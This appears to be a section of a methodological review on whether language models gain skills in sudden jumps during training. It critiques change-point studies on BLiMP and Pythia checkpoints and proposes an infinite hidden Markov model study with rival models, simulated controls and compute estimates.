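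A flat score can also hide progress that only later training reveals. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, taken after 462 and 839 billion tokens of training, that both scored 3.5% on a mathematics test. After further training with rewards for correct answers, the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5% at best and the later one 55%. An iHMM fitted to the original scores would have put both checkpoints in the same state, although something relevant had evidently changed between them. Two checkpoints are too few to show whether that change was sudden.

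### Change points in grammar

Other researchers have looked for change points in behaviour, which would be more direct evidence of a jump in capability. For *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained one small language model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 classes of grammatical contrast. Each class has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not.

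They looked for changes in how much more probable the grammatical sentences were than the ungrammatical ones under the model, rather than in the percentage of pairs it got right. This avoids the artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. In 34 classes, the model gave the grammatical sentences higher probability both early and late in training, and in nine it began to do so late. In the remaining 24, it generally gave the ungrammatical sentences higher probability from early on, and mostly continued to. A model can therefore settle into a stable pattern that makes it worse at a test.

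Manna and colleagues conclude that much of the structure forms in a critical period that ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000 of a 30,800-step run. Their main method, a version of CUSUM, tries every division of the series and chooses the one with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. It always finds a change point, even when the series climbs steadily. For the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the difference is 3 for every division. With noise added, the chosen division will tend to be near one end, where one average covers few checkpoints and is least stable.

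The results fit this pattern. Of the 67 change points, 33 are at step 350 or step 1,250, and 19 are at step 20,000 or later. Only two fall between steps 5,000 and 7,000. Some of the early change points may be real, since a lot changes early in training. But the averages that Manna and colleagues report for each group, such as 7,351 for the 34 classes above, mostly combine very early change points with very late ones.

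The second method, from a software package called ruptures, often gave different results from CUSUM. For one test of whether determiners match their nouns ("this" with a singular, "these" with a plural), CUSUM put the change at step 20,000 and ruptures put it at step 6,850. All 67 estimates from ruptures fall on one of five steps between 3,450 and 9,750, so the search probably used a coarse grid. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was set to rise for 32,000 steps, longer than the whole run. If the listed settings are right, the updates grew throughout training, which could by itself make changes speed up partway through.

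Two studies of Pythia show how much the timing of a "phase transition" depends on the measurement. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a transition in the 1-billion-parameter model between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 60 to 1,900), when accuracy on BLiMP rose from about 50% to above 90%. The rise looks very sudden on a linear axis, where it takes up just over 1% of the run, but the number of training tokens grew about 31-fold in that time, and the suite has several checkpoints within it. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied a standard change-point method to 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model, using an internal measure of how steeply information about grammar rises from layer to layer, and found a change at step 256. The weight statistics put the first change for models of that size at about step 18,000 on average, roughly 70 times later.

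### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

A smooth total can be the sum of many sudden gains, as in the model of knowledge "quanta" that Michaud and colleagues proposed. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find such gains without knowing in advance what they were. They split the loss in two ways:

1. They followed the loss on each token separately, because different tokens may depend on different skills.
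2. They divided each change in a token's loss among different directions of movement in the space of all the weights, because one token may depend on several skills.

POLCA finds the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, then groups tokens whose loss changed similarly along the same direction.

The clearest test used a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. It had to learn each digit of the answer and when to carry a 1. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves roughly separated the digits but not the carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of the groups found with POLCA. This is strong evidence that POLCA can find a real skill that the ordinary curves don't separate.

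It is weaker evidence that the network learned the skill suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if it comes, on average, after the total loss has flattened at step 1,000. By this measure, 36% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration. On a straight line with a little noise, that point could fall anywhere in the 10,000 steps and would average about step 5,000, so it would count as a hidden breakthrough. The definition gives the timing of a change, but a separate test is needed to show that the change was a jump.

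A sudden drop in loss along one direction also isn't necessarily a sudden gain in ability, because the network's behavior depends on the sum over all directions, and a rise along one can cancel a drop along another. Before grouping the tokens for each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed those whose loss rose along that direction, nearly half of them on average, so the remaining curves had to go down.

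Similar groups appeared in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as words that follow a comma. For some groups, the loss fell on one while it rose on another, so neither change was visible in the total loss.

Baherwani and colleagues observed a jump in the outputs themselves. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three input bits. The total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and each drop came when the network learned one more output bit. The drop they examined most closely coincided with two attention heads focusing on the right inputs. The evidence for suddenness is much better here, because the loss on a single output fell abruptly and the mechanism changed in a matching way at the same time.

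### The missing application

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have fitted an iHMM to AI benchmark scores across checkpoints. Four searches of the arXiv preprint server found no such study, but they could have missed a blog post, a company's internal work or a paper published only in a journal.

The closest work is the study of mice, which used an infinite model, and the studies of network weights, which used finite ones.

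### A first study on public checkpoints

A first study could use the repeated Pythia runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters and test all 154 checkpoints of each run instead of 27.

BLiMP would be a suitable test, because each of its 67 classes tests a narrow skill and much of the learning seems to happen where Pythia's checkpoints are closest together. The researchers should save the answer to every pair and the difference in probability between its two sentences, so that they can check any phase boundary on a continuous measure. Running BLiMP on 3,080 checkpoints means scoring about 413 million short sentences. At ten tokens per sentence, that takes around 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or less than seven hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. Downloading and loading the checkpoints would probably take longer.

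For each skill and model size, the main model could be an iHMM with slow drift:

probability of leaving the current state during a gap Δ = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

next state, after leaving ~ π_{current state}

drift: dₜ ~ N(dₜ₋₁, qΔ)

log-odds of the score = μ_{state} + dₜ + noise

The ten seeds would share one list of states and their levels μ, but each run would have its own sequence of states and its own drift d. The rate λ replaces stickiness and allows for unevenly spaced checkpoints. The noise should have heavy tails so that one stray checkpoint doesn't create a regime. The researchers should fit the model twice, once with Δ in training steps and once in the logarithm of steps.

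The study also needs to compare the infinite hidden Markov model with other models that could fit the data better. Two come from existing methods for dating when an ability emerges. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three joined straight lines to a curve and takes the first joint as the point of emergence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fits a flat line that turns upwards. Both can describe a trend break without a jump, in which a gradual rise has a clear beginning.

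| Rival model | What it would mean if it predicted best |
|---|---|
| One state with drift | No separate regimes |
| S-curve in log-odds, with most of the rise spread over at least four gaps | A smooth rise |
| Flat line that turns upwards, or three joined lines | A change of pace without a jump |
| Levels that can change but never return | Jumps, but no use for recurring states |
| As many states as the iHMM, in blocks of equal length | Boundaries that carry no information |

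Without its limit, the S-curve could imitate any jump. The researchers would compare all the models by how well they predict whole checkpoints left out of the fit.

Simulated controls should have the same checkpoints, number of questions and noise as the real series. Some would rise smoothly, some would jump between two adjacent checkpoints, some would jump and later fall back, and some would be smooth apart from one stray checkpoint. Running the whole procedure on these controls would give its error rates. These matter because there would be 1,340 real series (67 skills, ten seeds and two sizes), so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 67 false jumps if none of the series had a real one.

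The study can also include real controls. The ability to copy repeated sequences should jump early in training, and the partial loss of induction in the 70-million-parameter model would test whether the method detects a decline. The learning rate after its initial rise could serve as a smooth control. It follows half a cosine wave, so any regimes the iHMM finds in it are false.

Evidence for a jump in a particular skill would include most of the following:

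- The boundary has a probability of at least 95% in one gap between checkpoints, with either way of measuring Δ.
- It survives drift variances at which the boundaries in the simulated smooth rises have disappeared.
- It stays in the same gap when the researchers resample the questions or use the differences in probability.
- The iHMM predicts the missing checkpoints better than the S-curve does, by more than it does in nearly all the simulated smooth series.

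The ability should rise steeply with every random seed, though it can appear at very different times in otherwise similar runs.

A long series of small steps that disappears once the model includes a little drift would be evidence against a jump. Another useful check is to refit the model with only every fourth checkpoint. If the regimes are only approximating a gradual rise, their number should fall by more than a third, because it grows with the cube root of the number of measurements. A large jump between two long plateaus would remain.

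The same study could also test whether jumps tend to occur near the boundaries between training phases. Five phases have four boundaries, so a jump equally likely to occur in any of the 153 gaps would fall within two gaps of a boundary about 13% of the time. A much higher figure would be the first good evidence that general weight statistics mark changes in ability, unless dividing training into blocks of equal length gave a similar figure.

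The most likely problem is that many skills will improve between steps 512 and 2,000, where the only checkpoint is at step 1,000. A boundary there would show only that most of the rise took less than 488 or 1,000 steps, depending on the gap. The researchers could retrain the 160-million-parameter model for its first 3,000 steps and save a checkpoint every ten steps, which would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 17 hours at the same speed. This would divide the two gaps into about 150. The case for a jump would be far stronger if the rise still took place within one or two of these shorter gaps, whereas a rise spread over 50 would mean that the skill had improved gradually and the public checkpoints were too sparse to show it.
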